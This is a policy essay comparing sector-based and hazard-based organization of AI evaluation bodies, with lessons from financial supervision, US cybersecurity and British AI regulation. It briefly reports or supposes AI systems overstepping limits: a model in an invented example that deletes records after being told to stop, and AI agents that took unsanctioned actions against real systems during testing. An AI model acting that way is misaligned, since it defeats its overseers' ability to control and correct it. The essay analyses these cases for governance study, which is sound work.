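# Should AI evaluation bodies be organized by economic sector or by hazard type?

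## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI evaluation body is an organization that tests AI models or systems and reports what it finds, with or without legal power to act on the findings. Britain founded the first national one, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute within the standards agency NIST. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Older authorities also examine AI. Bank supervisors look at the software that banks rely on, and medical-device regulators look at the software inside devices.

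Governments can divide AI evaluation in two ways. They can have each sector regulator (a public authority responsible for one field of economic activity) evaluate the AI used in its field. Or they can set up bodies that test models for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, wherever people use the models. Some countries do a little of each. The arrangement matters most for cross-cutting risks, which arise in one model and can cause harm in several sectors, so no single sector regulator sees all of the risk.

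### Sectors, hazards and capabilities

A sector is a field of economic activity, like banking or health care. A hazard is a source of possible harm, defined by how the harm comes about rather than by the industry it affects. Cyberattack is a hazard, since an attacker can use much the same methods against a bank and a hospital. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that the people responsible for it cannot correct or stop.

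A capability is something a model can do, such as carry out a multi-step cyberattack. Evaluators can seldom observe a hazard before it harms someone, so they test capabilities as evidence. This evidence is indirect because safeguards may keep most people from using a model to break into a network even if it can, and a chatbot can give a patient a dangerous answer without any remarkable capability. A hazard-organized body is an evaluation body or regulator that divides its teams and tests by hazard or capability.

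Few people would need these distinctions if every AI system did one job. A program that scores loan applications falls under the credit regulator, and its makers built it for a task that anyone can check. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons such a program is easy to evaluate. The evaluator has an obvious target, because the developers trained the program toward a stated objective. The range of inputs is limited. A second evaluator with the same data and metrics can repeat the result.

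A general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and which companies build into products across many sectors, offers none of these footholds. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Developers train general-purpose models on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word, so there is no single task to score them on. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that training fixes a model's capabilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that they are not visible from any single application. A bank supervisor and a hospital regulator may therefore be examining products built on the same model, with the same dangerous abilities, without knowing it.

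Neither may be able to examine the model itself. Model access is an evaluator's ability to test a model directly, before or after release, by agreement or by law. Sector regulators usually have power over the bank or the employer. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) reports that American agencies typically do not regulate the providers of general-purpose systems, and at most indirectly regulate vendors whose software serves a regulated activity.

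### Four jobs that often go under one name

People arguing about who should "oversee" AI tend to treat four jobs as one. For a hospital AI assistant that suggests drug doses, testing means measuring what the assistant, or the model beneath it, does. Setting standards means deciding what testers should measure and which results are good enough. Supervising means monitoring a firm over time by asking for its records, questioning its managers and expecting it to fix problems. Enforcing means compelling someone to act, for example with a fine or an order to withdraw the product.

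One organization can do all four, though in AI it rarely does. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in their twenty jurisdictions, and only six are in binding law. Most of the provisions name a kind of test but set no standard for what score counts as failing. Eleven of the jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the European Union's can act on its own findings. A government could therefore centralize testing and leave enforcement with the sector regulators, or the reverse, and a good argument for centralizing one job may not apply well to another.

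### Gulick's list and Simon's objection

The underlying problem is much older than AI. In 1937 Luther Gulick, an American scholar of public administration, set out four bases on which an organization can group its workers. It can group them by purpose (the service they provide), process (their skill or profession), clientele (the people they serve), or place. A city that organizes its departments by purpose spreads its engineers and lawyers among them, and loses some of what they would gain from working with others in their profession.

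The political scientist Herbert Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, compared principles of this kind to proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. He imagined a health department that complains it has no control over school health and asks the school board to hand the work over. The school board, in turn, complains that it has no control over children's health and asks for all health work with school-age children. Each request follows a sound principle of organization, and the principles cannot settle which should win. Simon argued that wherever an organization divides its work, it gains the advantages of one basis by sacrificing those of the other three.

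He also found the labels ambiguous. A typist types in order to reproduce a letter, and reproduces the letter in order to answer an inquiry, so reproducing the letter is both the purpose of the typing and part of the process of answering the inquiry. Whether a bureau counts as a purpose bureau or a process bureau similarly depends on the department it belongs to. AI oversight has the same ambiguity. A cyber team inside a banking supervisor is a hazard team within a sector body. Italy's data protection authority, which in 2023 barred ChatGPT from the Italian market until OpenAI met a series of requirements, is hard to classify because it is an old regulator with legal powers, but its field is a type of harm that crosses industries. Governments choose between sector and hazard separately at each level of an organization, and can choose differently each time.

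Simon's paper became famous for demolishing Gulick's work, a reputation that is unfair to Gulick. Georgiou (2013), in *A Blast at the Past*, counted 14 advantages and 16 disadvantages that Gulick himself had attached to the four bases in his 1937 text. Gulick had also written that there is apparently "no one most effective system" of dividing departments. On this point, the two men were closer than that reputation suggests. Simon advised treating each principle as one consideration among several, as an architect weighs closet space against a larger living room, and using research to determine how much weight each deserves.

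Simon's demand for evidence is the part of his argument most relevant to AI. In 1918, a British government committee had concluded that organizing departments by clientele leads to low-quality "Lilliputian administration." Simon replied that the committee had shown no reason why a child health unit should do worse work in a department of child welfare than in a department of health. Likewise, any benefit from moving a team of cyber testers from a bank supervisor to a central institute has to come from what the move changes, such as whom the testers talk to, which models they can access, and whose orders they follow.

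### The sector-by-hazard grid

A sector-by-hazard grid is a table with sectors as rows and hazards as columns. It shows which body covers each cell and which cells are empty. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

A country has six sector regulators and three hazards to guard against. Businesses in all six sectors use products built on the same general-purpose model. Each regulator opens an investigation when it receives five reports of the same kind of fault within a year. The cells show how many reports each regulator received.

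| Sector | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Health | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Employment | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Energy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Education | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Advertising | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *All sectors pooled* | *8* | *0* | *12* |

If every regulator builds its own tests for every hazard, the country pays for 18 testing programmes, one for each pairing of regulator and hazard. Three central programmes, one per hazard, could examine the same model. The saving would be smaller than the drop from 18 to three suggests, because each sector would still need someone to interpret the results and apply them. Some duplication is also worth having, since a second team may catch what the first one missed.

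The loss-of-control column shows the harder problem. In each of the six sectors, the model has twice deleted records after its users told it to stop. Two reports are below the alarm threshold of five, so every regulator closes its file. Pooled, the twelve reports are more than double the threshold and suggest that the fault lies in the model. The banking regulator does catch the cluster of six cyberattacks in its own sector. Division by sector therefore works well when incidents are concentrated in one industry, but badly when they are spread thinly across many.

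Pooling reports can also cause false alarms. If each of the six sectors produced one unrelated complaint that someone filed under loss of control, the total would set off an alarm at five although nothing was wrong with the model. To prevent this, a central body has to raise the threshold or use a common reporting form to check whether the reports describe the same fault in the same model. The column for biological weapons shows a limit of reporting in general. Its six zeros do not show that the model is safe, because nobody in these industries would be in a position to file such a report before an attack. Only a test of the model could provide information about this hazard beforehand.

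In the reverse case, testers find that the model answers 2% of factual questions wrongly. At that rate, an advertising agency that asks it for 10,000 product descriptions gets about 200 with a mistake, which an editor fixes or a customer ignores. A hospital that asks it for 10,000 drug doses gets about 200 wrong doses. The test result is the same for both, but the harm depends on what a mistake does, how quickly someone notices it, and whether a pharmacist checks the answer. Testers who have only the model can't see any of this. The error rate may also be different in the hospital, because the questions are different.

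### The case for sectors

Supporters of sector regulation begin with the drug doses. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model is a poor legal target because its uses have no common aim for a rule to serve. People use the same model to screen job applicants, which raises worries about discrimination, to write children's stories, which might contain unsuitable content, and to draft legal documents, which risks exposing clients' secrets. These uses mostly share technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to build it, which are poor predictors of the harms. Rules for the model as a whole therefore become broad but shallow. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and their effects.

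Park (2024), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, reaches a similar position by comparing countries. He prefers a "context-specific" approach, which tailors rules to each use, to the EU's "horizontal" approach, which assumes that AI systems have common causes of harm and applies one package of rules to the high-risk ones. NVIDIA and IBM have also asked for regulation by use case, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024), which opposes their position.

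Sector regulators also already have legal powers and staff. MacCarthy collected statements from 2023 in which members of the US Federal Trade Commission insisted that existing law on deception and discrimination covers AI with no exemption. In finance, an existing supervisory relationship can give guidance force even without a statute, because a bank that ignores the guidance can expect its supervisor to ask about it at their next contact. Schwab and colleagues found five documents on AI addressed to financial firms, none of them a statute, yet classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable.

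The weakest premise here is that every serious harm involves a use that some regulator already oversees. If an intruder uses a model to attack a hospital, the health regulator supervises the hospital but not the intruder, who holds no licence from any regulator. The Center for AI Policy raises this objection about capabilities that fall outside every existing mandate. Schwab and colleagues also observe that, under existing rules, even a grave model failure may not trigger a reporting duty if it causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction.

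Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, instead of concentrating on the AI system, and to strengthen whatever constraints along that chain can limit the damage. For a biological weapon, that could mean controls on laboratory materials. This is a good approach when the chain has a physical bottleneck, but it helps less with cyberattacks, where an attacker may need little beyond a computer and the model.

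### The case for hazard bodies

The most practical argument on the other side is that expertise is scarce. MacCarthy reports that Anton Korinek, a scholar at the Brookings Institution, favored a separate agency for issues that cut across specialized regulators. Its staff would need extraordinary skill in machine learning but little knowledge of particular businesses, and they would provide technical knowledge to everyone else. MacCarthy took no side on Korinek's agency. He wanted a regulator for digital industries that would handle AI only within those industries. The Center for AI Policy called for a central regulator that could act before a model's release and would place greater demands on more capable models. One of its reasons was that having many agencies do the same work would be wasteful.

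The other argument concerns causes. If a fault lies in the model, repairing the model repairs every product built on it at once, and a tester with model access may find the fault before any sector has a report to file. For example, Schwab and colleagues cite AISI's July 2026 account of nineteen occasions, in ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Testers saw this during capability testing. The account also shows that testing carries its own risk, because the tests themselves reached the outside world.

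This case depends on the premise that results from testing a model are informative about harm in use. Wang and colleagues say this relationship is often tenuous, since the tasks in common benchmarks seldom resemble what people do with the models. Defenders of hazard bodies can reply that this objection is strong for ordinary mistakes like wrong doses, where the harm depends on the setting, but much weaker for the ability to design a pathogen, which is alarming in any setting. The best evidence would come from tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it. Only two of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues examined concerned such tests.

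Some people who argue for one structure also accept the other. Park proposes both rules that vary with how AI is used and national AI safety institutes that test high-performance general-purpose models against shared standards and recognize each other's results. His scheme divides work by function, testing or regulation, as much as by subject.

### Hubs, spokes and the price of centralizing

A hub-and-spoke design builds on the same idea. A central body supplies expertise and testing, and sector regulators apply them in their fields. In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to make AI accountable. In response, Google proposed a hub-and-spoke arrangement with NIST at the center and argued against a "Department of AI". Another proposal was for a "meta-agency" that would work with other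 agencies. NTIA later urged the federal government to strengthen its capacity across sectors, with tasks that could include keeping registries of high-risk AI deployments, AI audits, and "AI adverse incidents". The six regulators in the invented example lacked a registry of incidents.

Eighty years ago, Simon described the likely weak point of such designs. A city's training officer advises the police on training but has no authority over them. When the officer and the police chief disagree, the chief wins, however much the officer knows about training. A hub that can only advise is in the same position when a sector regulator finds its advice inconvenient.

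Giving the hub more authority has other drawbacks. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) weighs centralization using the history of international organizations. Central bodies carry more political weight and avoid duplicate effort, including the expense of hiring machine-learning experts several times over. They are also slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to take effect. Once in place, central bodies can be brittle, because lobbyists need to capture only one body and a single failure affects everything it governs, whereas many small bodies would all have to fail at once. The paper adds that a fragmented system can also be captured, since only rich and powerful players can afford to send people to every forum.

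Cihon and colleagues' evidence concerns treaties among states, so it only partly applies to a single government. States can stay out of a treaty they find too strict, while a legislature can order its agencies to take part. Brittleness and lobbying are as much a problem for domestic bodies as for international ones. One example is especially relevant to hazard bodies, because it shows that they have blind spots between hazards, much as sector regulators have them between sectors. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty against the single hazard of ozone loss, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Resolving the conflict took an amendment decades later. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do good, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

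### What twenty jurisdictions have done

Governments have mostly not chosen between the pure designs. Schwab and colleagues collected 101 legal and policy instruments on general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya, as they stood on 30 July 2026. The sample is not random and excludes the United States and China. Twenty-five of the instruments are sectoral, meaning each governs one field of activity, such as finance or elections, and includes rules on AI within it. These contain 97 of the 382 provisions. The sectoral instruments all come from ten jurisdictions, and the other ten use only AI-wide instruments.

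The remaining three-quarters are not necessarily organized by hazard. Schwab and colleagues call an instrument horizontal if it is about AI as such, and a horizontal strategy or ethics code may mention no particular hazard. Their count is relevant to the choice because it shows what sectoral rules cover. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. The enforceable sectoral provisions all apply to systems already running inside a supervised organization. Close to four in five of the 144 bodies in the study existed before they took on AI.

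No one has built the pooled bottom row of the grid either. Under every reporting duty in the study, a single actor reports on what it controls. No instrument requires anyone to combine reports across providers or compare them across models, so none of the twenty jurisdictions has an official recipient for a fault that becomes visible only when reports are combined.

### Three questions for any case

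Simon complained that descriptions of organizations show the departments but omit who decides what and who informs whom. Three questions fill this gap for AI, and they apply to a bank supervisor as well as to a testing institute.

1. Did anyone find the risk? Someone needed the skill to look for it, and either model access or enough reports to see a pattern.
2. Did the finding reach those who needed it? A result that stays with the developer or the testers protects nobody downstream.
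3. Could they act on it? The people who received the finding needed legal power over the right company, or at least the means to protect themselves, while there was still time.

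## Two older precedents: financial supervision and US cybersecurity

Most countries once had separate supervisors for banks, insurers and securities firms. This worked while each kind of firm kept to its own business. By the 1990s banks were selling insurance, insurers were selling products much like bank deposits, and some large groups combined banking, insurance and securities business. In 1995 Michael Taylor, an English writer on regulation, proposed a structure he called "twin peaks". *Redrawing the regulatory map* (Taylor, 1997) describes it as two government commissions, one for financial stability and one for consumer protection, in place of the old division by industry.

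The first peak handles prudential supervision, checking whether a firm can pay what it owes to depositors or policyholders. The second supervises conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers and the markets. Both work across all the industries, so the division is by type of harm.

The two jobs can also conflict. A bank that is running short of cash may want to keep quiet because the news could start a run, but people buying its shares would want to know. A supervisor responsible for both jobs has to sacrifice one, perhaps without telling anyone. Under twin peaks, neither body leads the other. Each is supposed to pursue its own remit single-mindedly (Schmulow 2016, *Twin Peaks*).

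Australia adopted the plan first, in 1998, after a government inquiry chaired by Stan Wallis. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) became the prudential regulator and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) the conduct regulator. Britain had considered Taylor's idea but rejected it in favor of a single regulator, the Financial Services Authority. *The Road From "Twin Peaks"* (Taylor, 2009) recounts that debate. In 2013, after the 2008 financial crisis, Britain replaced the single regulator with a prudential authority at the Bank of England and a separate Financial Conduct Authority.

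### Four ways to divide financial supervision

Specialists usually sort countries into four models. The table applies each of them to a bank that starts selling life insurance.

| Model | What decides who supervises | Who supervises the bank's insurance sales | Examples in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | The firm's legal status | The bank supervisor | China, Mexico |
| Functional | The type of business | The insurance regulator | Italy, France |
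| Integrated | Nothing, as one body covers all firms | The single regulator | Britain, Japan |
| Twin peaks | The type of harm | One body checks that the bank can pay claims, another checks how it sells the policies | Australia, the Netherlands |

Real systems are messier than this. The United States mixed the first two models and added dozens of state agencies.

The institutional and functional models both divide oversight by sector, but they can assign the same AI system to different regulators. Suppose a hospital buys software to screen job applicants. Under the institutional model, the health regulator oversees the software because a hospital is using it, while under the functional model, the employment regulator does because the hospital is using it to hire. People who want "sector regulators" to oversee AI often don't say which model they mean.

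### AIG: a risk spread over several supervisors

In 2008 American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance organization, with over $1 trillion in assets. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the US government's financial rescues, described who supervised each part of AIG. State regulators covered the American insurance companies, and foreign regulators covered the insurers abroad. The Securities and Exchange Commission had a relationship with several subsidiaries. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a small federal agency for savings banks, supervised the parent company because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total.

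The trouble came mainly from a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products. It sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's losses if a loan or bond defaults. Many of AIG's swaps covered securities backed by risky American mortgages. A 2000 law had exempted such swaps from regulation by either of the federal agencies that might have overseen them, and state insurance regulators had no authority over the subsidiary.

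OTS did examine the subsidiary. Michael Finn, one of the agency's regional directors, gave the agency's account to the Panel in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010). In March 2006 OTS told AIG's board about weaknesses in the subsidiary's stress testing, accounting policies and risk management. By then the subsidiary had already stopped selling the swaps because it had noticed that mortgage lending standards were falling, but it still carried $80 billion of obligations. OTS examined it again from April to July 2007, and the agency's *Targeted Review* (2007) put the subsidiary's size at $119 billion. According to Finn, OTS recommended that AIG revisit the assumptions in its financial models, which until June of that year had shown only a remote chance of losses on the swaps, even in the worst case.

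OTS took a formal enforcement action in June 2007, but it was against the small savings bank, over its mortgage lending. It also made AIG set aside $128 million to help the borrowers. This was reasonable for an agency whose job was to protect savings banks and their customers. Finn argued that OTS's legal role was to stop holding companies from harming the savings bank, not to protect them from their own mistakes. The Panel disagreed, concluding that OTS had both the power and the duty to identify AIG's risks and make the company reduce them.

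Meanwhile AIG had made a second large bet on mortgages. Its life insurers lent out securities in return for cash and put much of the cash into mortgage-backed securities. State insurance regulators oversaw these companies and, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, had been working with AIG to shrink the exposure. When mortgages collapsed, the buyers of the swaps and the borrowers of the securities demanded cash at the same time. A lawyer for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the result a "double death spiral". On September 16, 2008 the New York Fed lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* records that the stake eventually reached 92 percent and that the assistance ended in 2013 with the Fed's loans repaid.

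AIG resembles the loss-of-control column in the invented grid, since the same cause was at work in two places with different supervisors. Unlike the grid, though, AIG had a supervisor responsible for the whole group. OTS was its consolidated supervisor, and from 2006 it held yearly meetings with AIG's other regulators. It approached the group through its savings bank, but the largest danger was elsewhere. Few people knew that OTS had this role. LAist reported that when the agency's acting director told senators that OTS was AIG's regulator, one of them replied that he had assumed there wasn't one.

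The Panel thought a more coherent regulatory structure was unlikely to have prevented the build-up of risks that AIG's own managers failed to understand. Advocates of reorganization often cite AIG to support their case.

### HIH: a failure under the new structure

Australia's new system had been running for less than three years when HIH, the country's second-largest general insurer, collapsed in March 2001. Early estimates of the losses ranged from 3.6 to 5.3 billion Australian dollars. *The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, HIH and the NAB (A)* (Padula, 2005) describes the collapse from the regulator's side.

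APRA had gone further than twin peaks required. Regulators in other countries that had merged their agencies mostly kept separate banking and insurance divisions. APRA put complicated groups in one division and simple firms in another, so an analyst might study an insurer one day and a bank the next. It did this to understand conglomerates better. But APRA lost experienced people during the merger, especially in general insurance, partly because it moved jobs from Canberra to Sydney. Industry also pressed it to cost less than the agencies it replaced.

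From September 2000 the team responsible for HIH had three of the eight analysts it needed, and two of the three were not fully functional. Its manager had little experience with general insurers. In December 2000 he received an accountants' report that called HIH's finances "delicately poised", which he took to mean that the company was on the threshold of a new direction. He skimmed the summary before leaving on a trip and passed the report to his supervisor, who read it in February. HIH went into provisional liquidation on March 15, 2001.

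APRA was also unsure what it could do. Its legal powers still came from industry-by-industry statutes and applied to licensed companies, while HIH's managers ran a group that also operated in Britain and the United States. Board members believed their only real power over a troubled insurer was to appoint an inspector, which could destroy the company as soon as the news got out. John Laker, a board member who later became chairman, said afterwards that APRA had milder options, such as asking for an independent actuarial review. HIH was lying to APRA's staff, who kept reporting that the company was fine, so nobody thought those options were needed.

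A lawyer for the Royal Commission that investigated the collapse said APRA had missed at least 17 opportunities in two years, Insurance Times reported. The commissioner was less critical. The Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003) quotes his finding that APRA fell short of what the public was entitled to expect, but that its failure to act did not contribute to the collapse. The main cause was that HIH had not set aside enough money for future claims. He recommended keeping the two-peak structure but urgently reviewing APRA's organization, including whether to create a specialist team for general insurers. Such a team would have restored an industry division one level down, as Simon's argument about levels would suggest.

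The old insurance regulator had been just as hands-off as APRA. In 1995 it approved HIH's purchase of another insurer despite misgivings in the due diligence reports. Reorganizing by type of harm did not make HIH insolvent, and an industry regulator might well have missed the insolvency too. But I think the reorganization hurt mainly because the transition drove away people who knew insurance when APRA most needed them.

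After HIH collapsed in 2001, APRA changed how it supervised firms but kept the structure. The Australian Treasury's *Aftermath of the HIH collapse* describes more frequent visits to firms, direct dealings with their boards and a more skeptical attitude. It lists this new culture among the reasons Australia came through the 2008 crisis well. Performance therefore went from poor in 2001 to good in 2008 under the same two-peak structure.

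### What comparisons between countries show

Taylor later recalled that before 1995, people who noticed the structure of regulation at all thought it made little practical difference. Researchers have since tested that view by comparing countries, with mixed results.

*Integrated financial supervision* (Cihak and Podpiera, 2008) used data on how well 84 countries complied with international supervisory standards. Countries with more integrated supervision had better insurance and securities supervision, and more consistency between sectors. The paper also found some support for twin peaks over other forms of integration. *The 'Twin Peaks' model of post-crisis banking supervision* (Sohn and Vyshnevskyi, 2017) found that twin peaks was associated with more efficient and stable financial institutions in data on 143 countries from 2004 to 2011.

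On the other side, Quintyn, Vega Pansini and Masciandaro (2011), in *The Economic Crisis*, found that reforms to the structure and governance of supervision were negatively correlated with economies' resilience in the crisis that began in 2007. Earlier studies had found weak positive effects, according to Bocconi University's *Financial supervision and central banking improvements which backfired*.

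These studies measure different things. Compliance with standards measures whether a country has the recommended rules and procedures, but a country can have all of them and still suffer a banking crisis. The number of countries is also misleading for twin peaks, because so few countries had adopted it. Of 17 important financial jurisdictions in 2008, only Australia and the Netherlands used the model, and the Netherlands did badly in the crisis. Schmulow, who favors twin peaks, says it is unclear how much of Australia's success came from the model and how much from luck and good fiscal policy.

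A harder problem is that countries do not choose their structures at random. Melecky and Podpiera (2012), in *Institutional structures of financial sector supervision, their drivers and emerging benchmark models*, studied 98 high- and middle-income countries and found that they tend to integrate supervision as they grow richer and their public governance improves. A country with an integrated regulator may therefore supervise well because it has capable officials who would have done well under the old structure too.

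The best available remedy is to follow the same countries over time. *Who Should Supervise?* (Eichengreen and Dincer, 2011) followed 140 countries between 1998 and 2010. Countries with independent supervisors outside the central bank had fewer bad loans relative to the size of the economy, even after adjusting for inflation, income, and fixed differences between countries and years. These adjustments account for lasting national traits, such as a long tradition of good administration, but not for changes that arrive with the reform, such as a bigger budget or a better director. The study also examines who supervises banks and how independent they are, rather than whether supervision should be organized by sector or hazard.

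The evidence suggests that structure has at most a modest effect, and gives no reliable estimate of its size. Other cases fit this conclusion. Bruegel (2023) found that China's financial supervision was already more streamlined on paper than that of the United States or the European Union, yet reforms in 2018 had not fixed its failures to regulate conglomerates and financial technology firms effectively. In May 2026 the head of the Bank for International Settlements, Pablo Hernández de Cos, pointed out that banks had failed in March 2023 while meeting their regulatory requirements. Starling Insights' *The Quest for Supervisory Effectiveness* (2026) summarizes his argument that supervisors need above all to remove whatever stops them from acting early.

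### What finance can teach AI evaluators

The closest parallel is between a financial conglomerate and a general-purpose model, since both cross the boundaries that regulators drew for simpler products. The AIG case also suggests a risk in naming a lead agency for AI. An agency whose main duty is to protect bank customers, for example, will probably focus most on the harms that affect them.

HIH is most relevant to staffing. If a government staffs a central AI institute by taking the few AI specialists from its health and banking regulators, those regulators could be left unable to understand what the institute tells them. Hiring new people for the institute avoids this, though it costs more.

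Other features of finance do not transfer to AI. Both regulators in a twin peaks system supervise firms that need a license to operate and must hand over their accounts. As MacCarthy reported, most American agencies have no such authority over the developers of general-purpose models. Financial losses are also measured in money, so a supervisor can add a bank's mortgage losses to an insurer's, but a wrong drug dose and a stolen password have no such common unit. Finally, twin peaks has only two broad objectives, which apply to nearly every financial firm, whereas a list of AI hazards can keep growing.

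### Cybersecurity: one hazard agency and sixteen sectors

American cybersecurity is closer to a hub-and-spoke design. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), founded in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security, is the hub. The government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns each one a "sector risk management agency", which serves as a spoke. The Treasury is responsible for financial services, the Department of Energy for energy, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. CISA itself is responsible for eight sectors, including communications and dams.

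CISA collects information about attacks, warns possible victims, scans for weaknesses and helps organizations recover. The sector agencies are supposed to know their industries, assess the risks in them and pass on what CISA learns. CISA can require civilian federal agencies to fix dangerous software flaws, but it mostly advises private companies. A sector agency can compel a company only if a separate law lets it. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to state inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the requirement that October.

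### Colonial Pipeline: who knew and who could act

The Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On May 7, 2021, the company found that criminals had encrypted part of its business network and were demanding a ransom. It shut the pipeline down to keep the attack from spreading to the systems that operate the pipeline, and restarted it on May 12. Drivers in the Southeast queued for gasoline. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half. Its chief executive told the Senate that the attackers had come in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password.

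Nobody in government had found this weakness beforehand. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, had authority over pipeline security. It could issue binding rules but had relied on voluntary guidelines. It had offered Colonial a voluntary cybersecurity assessment, which the company had put off.

Once the attack began, information about it and authority over the response went to different agencies. Colonial called the FBI, and the FBI told CISA. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, testified on May 11 that Colonial had not contacted his agency directly and that CISA was still waiting for technical details that might help it protect other companies. Colonial had no general duty to tell CISA anything. The White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response because the immediate danger was a fuel shortage. A year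 later, a fifth body, the Transportation Department's pipeline safety regulator, proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million, partly because the company had not planned properly for a manual restart.

TSA acted quickly because it already had the legal power to do so. Within three weeks of the attack, it ordered the operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. In July it ordered specific protections. The reporting order is a working example of a sector regulator using its powers to supply a hazard agency with information, although it took a national fuel scare to bring it about.

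### The auditors' findings, and the cuts of 2025

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned TSA about its weakness more than two years before the attack, in December 2018. The number of staff in TSA's pipeline security branch had ranged from one to 14 since 2010. At least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems that TSA considered riskiest had reported having no critical facilities, a term that TSA's guidelines did not define clearly.

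Later GAO audits found similar problems elsewhere. In February 2023, GAO reported that CISA had begun helping the sector agencies with their new legal duties but had set no dates for finishing the work. A January 2024 audit of ransomware in manufacturing, energy, health care and transportation found that the agencies responsible had not fully determined how widely companies in their sectors used the recommended protections, or whether federal help was reducing the risk.

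In 2022 Congress passed a law under which covered companies in all 16 sectors would have to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty starts only when CISA completes a detailed rule. The rule was due in October 2025, but the government postponed it to May 2026.

Other parts of the system weakened in the meantime. CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025. That March, the Department of Homeland Security abolished the council that had let companies and officials discuss threats in closed meetings. A 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks expired at the end of September, and in November Congress revived it only until January 30, 2026. These changes affected all the sectors at once, which is the brittleness that Cihon and colleagues expected of central bodies. The sector agencies kept their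 legal powers, but much of what they knew about attackers had come from the hub.

### What carries over from cybersecurity

CISA learned about the Colonial attack secondhand. The most useful lesson for a central AI institute is that it could easily learn about a dangerous model failure the same way if it depends on the goodwill of developers and their customers. Each sector regulator could remedy this by using its existing powers to require reports to the institute, as TSA did for CISA with its order. This would work for hospitals and banks that use AI, but it would not reach a developer outside every regulated sector.

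CISA's list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using is also worth copying. Each flaw has a standard identifying number, so a hospital and a power company can tell that they have the same problem. Federal agencies must repair the listed flaws by a deadline. AI has no equally accepted way to name a fault in a model.

The comparison does not hold for repairs. A company can usually install a software patch and check that the flaw is gone, but a hospital that rents access to a general-purpose model cannot retrain it. The hospital can switch the product off, restrict what staff use it for, or wait for the developer's fix, which may make the fault less frequent without removing it. So a warning from an AI institute is less useful to the organizations that receive it than a warning from CISA, unless someone also has power over the developer.

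## Britain: an institute that tests by hazard beside regulators that work by sector

Britain has both structures but no general AI law to connect them. Its sector regulators apply existing law to AI in their fields under a March 2023 policy. AISI, a research organization inside the government, tests frontier models and organizes those tests by hazard type.

### Five principles for existing regulators

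The government announced the sector policy in a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government decided against creating a new AI regulator and asked existing regulators to apply five principles. AI systems should be safe, secure and robust. They should be fair, and as transparent and explainable as is appropriate. Someone should be accountable for them, and people should be able to contest a harmful decision and obtain redress.

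The principles had no legal force, because ministers worried that rigid duties would slow innovation. A regulator could apply them only through powers it already had. The medicines regulator, for example, could act against an unsafe diagnostic tool but not against a separate company that had trained the model inside the tool. In the white paper, ministers did anticipate risks that fall between regulators, and they promised a central team to watch for them.

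In February 2024 the government set aside £10 million to help regulators build up their AI skills, and asked roughly a dozen of them to publish their plans by the end of April. An equal split among them would have given each less than £1 million. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee considered the £10 million far too little in its May report on AI governance.

Most regulators have since extended their existing rules to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write special rules for AI and lets firms test AI systems under its supervision. The Bank of England's supervisors introduced model risk principles that cover banks' AI as well as their older statistical models. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works with manufacturers and the health service to test AI medical devices. The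 data protection regulator investigated the privacy risks of Snap's chatbot, My AI, and closed the case in 2024 after Snap produced a fuller risk assessment. Ofcom, the regulator for communications and online safety, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualized images that people had made with the chatbot Grok.

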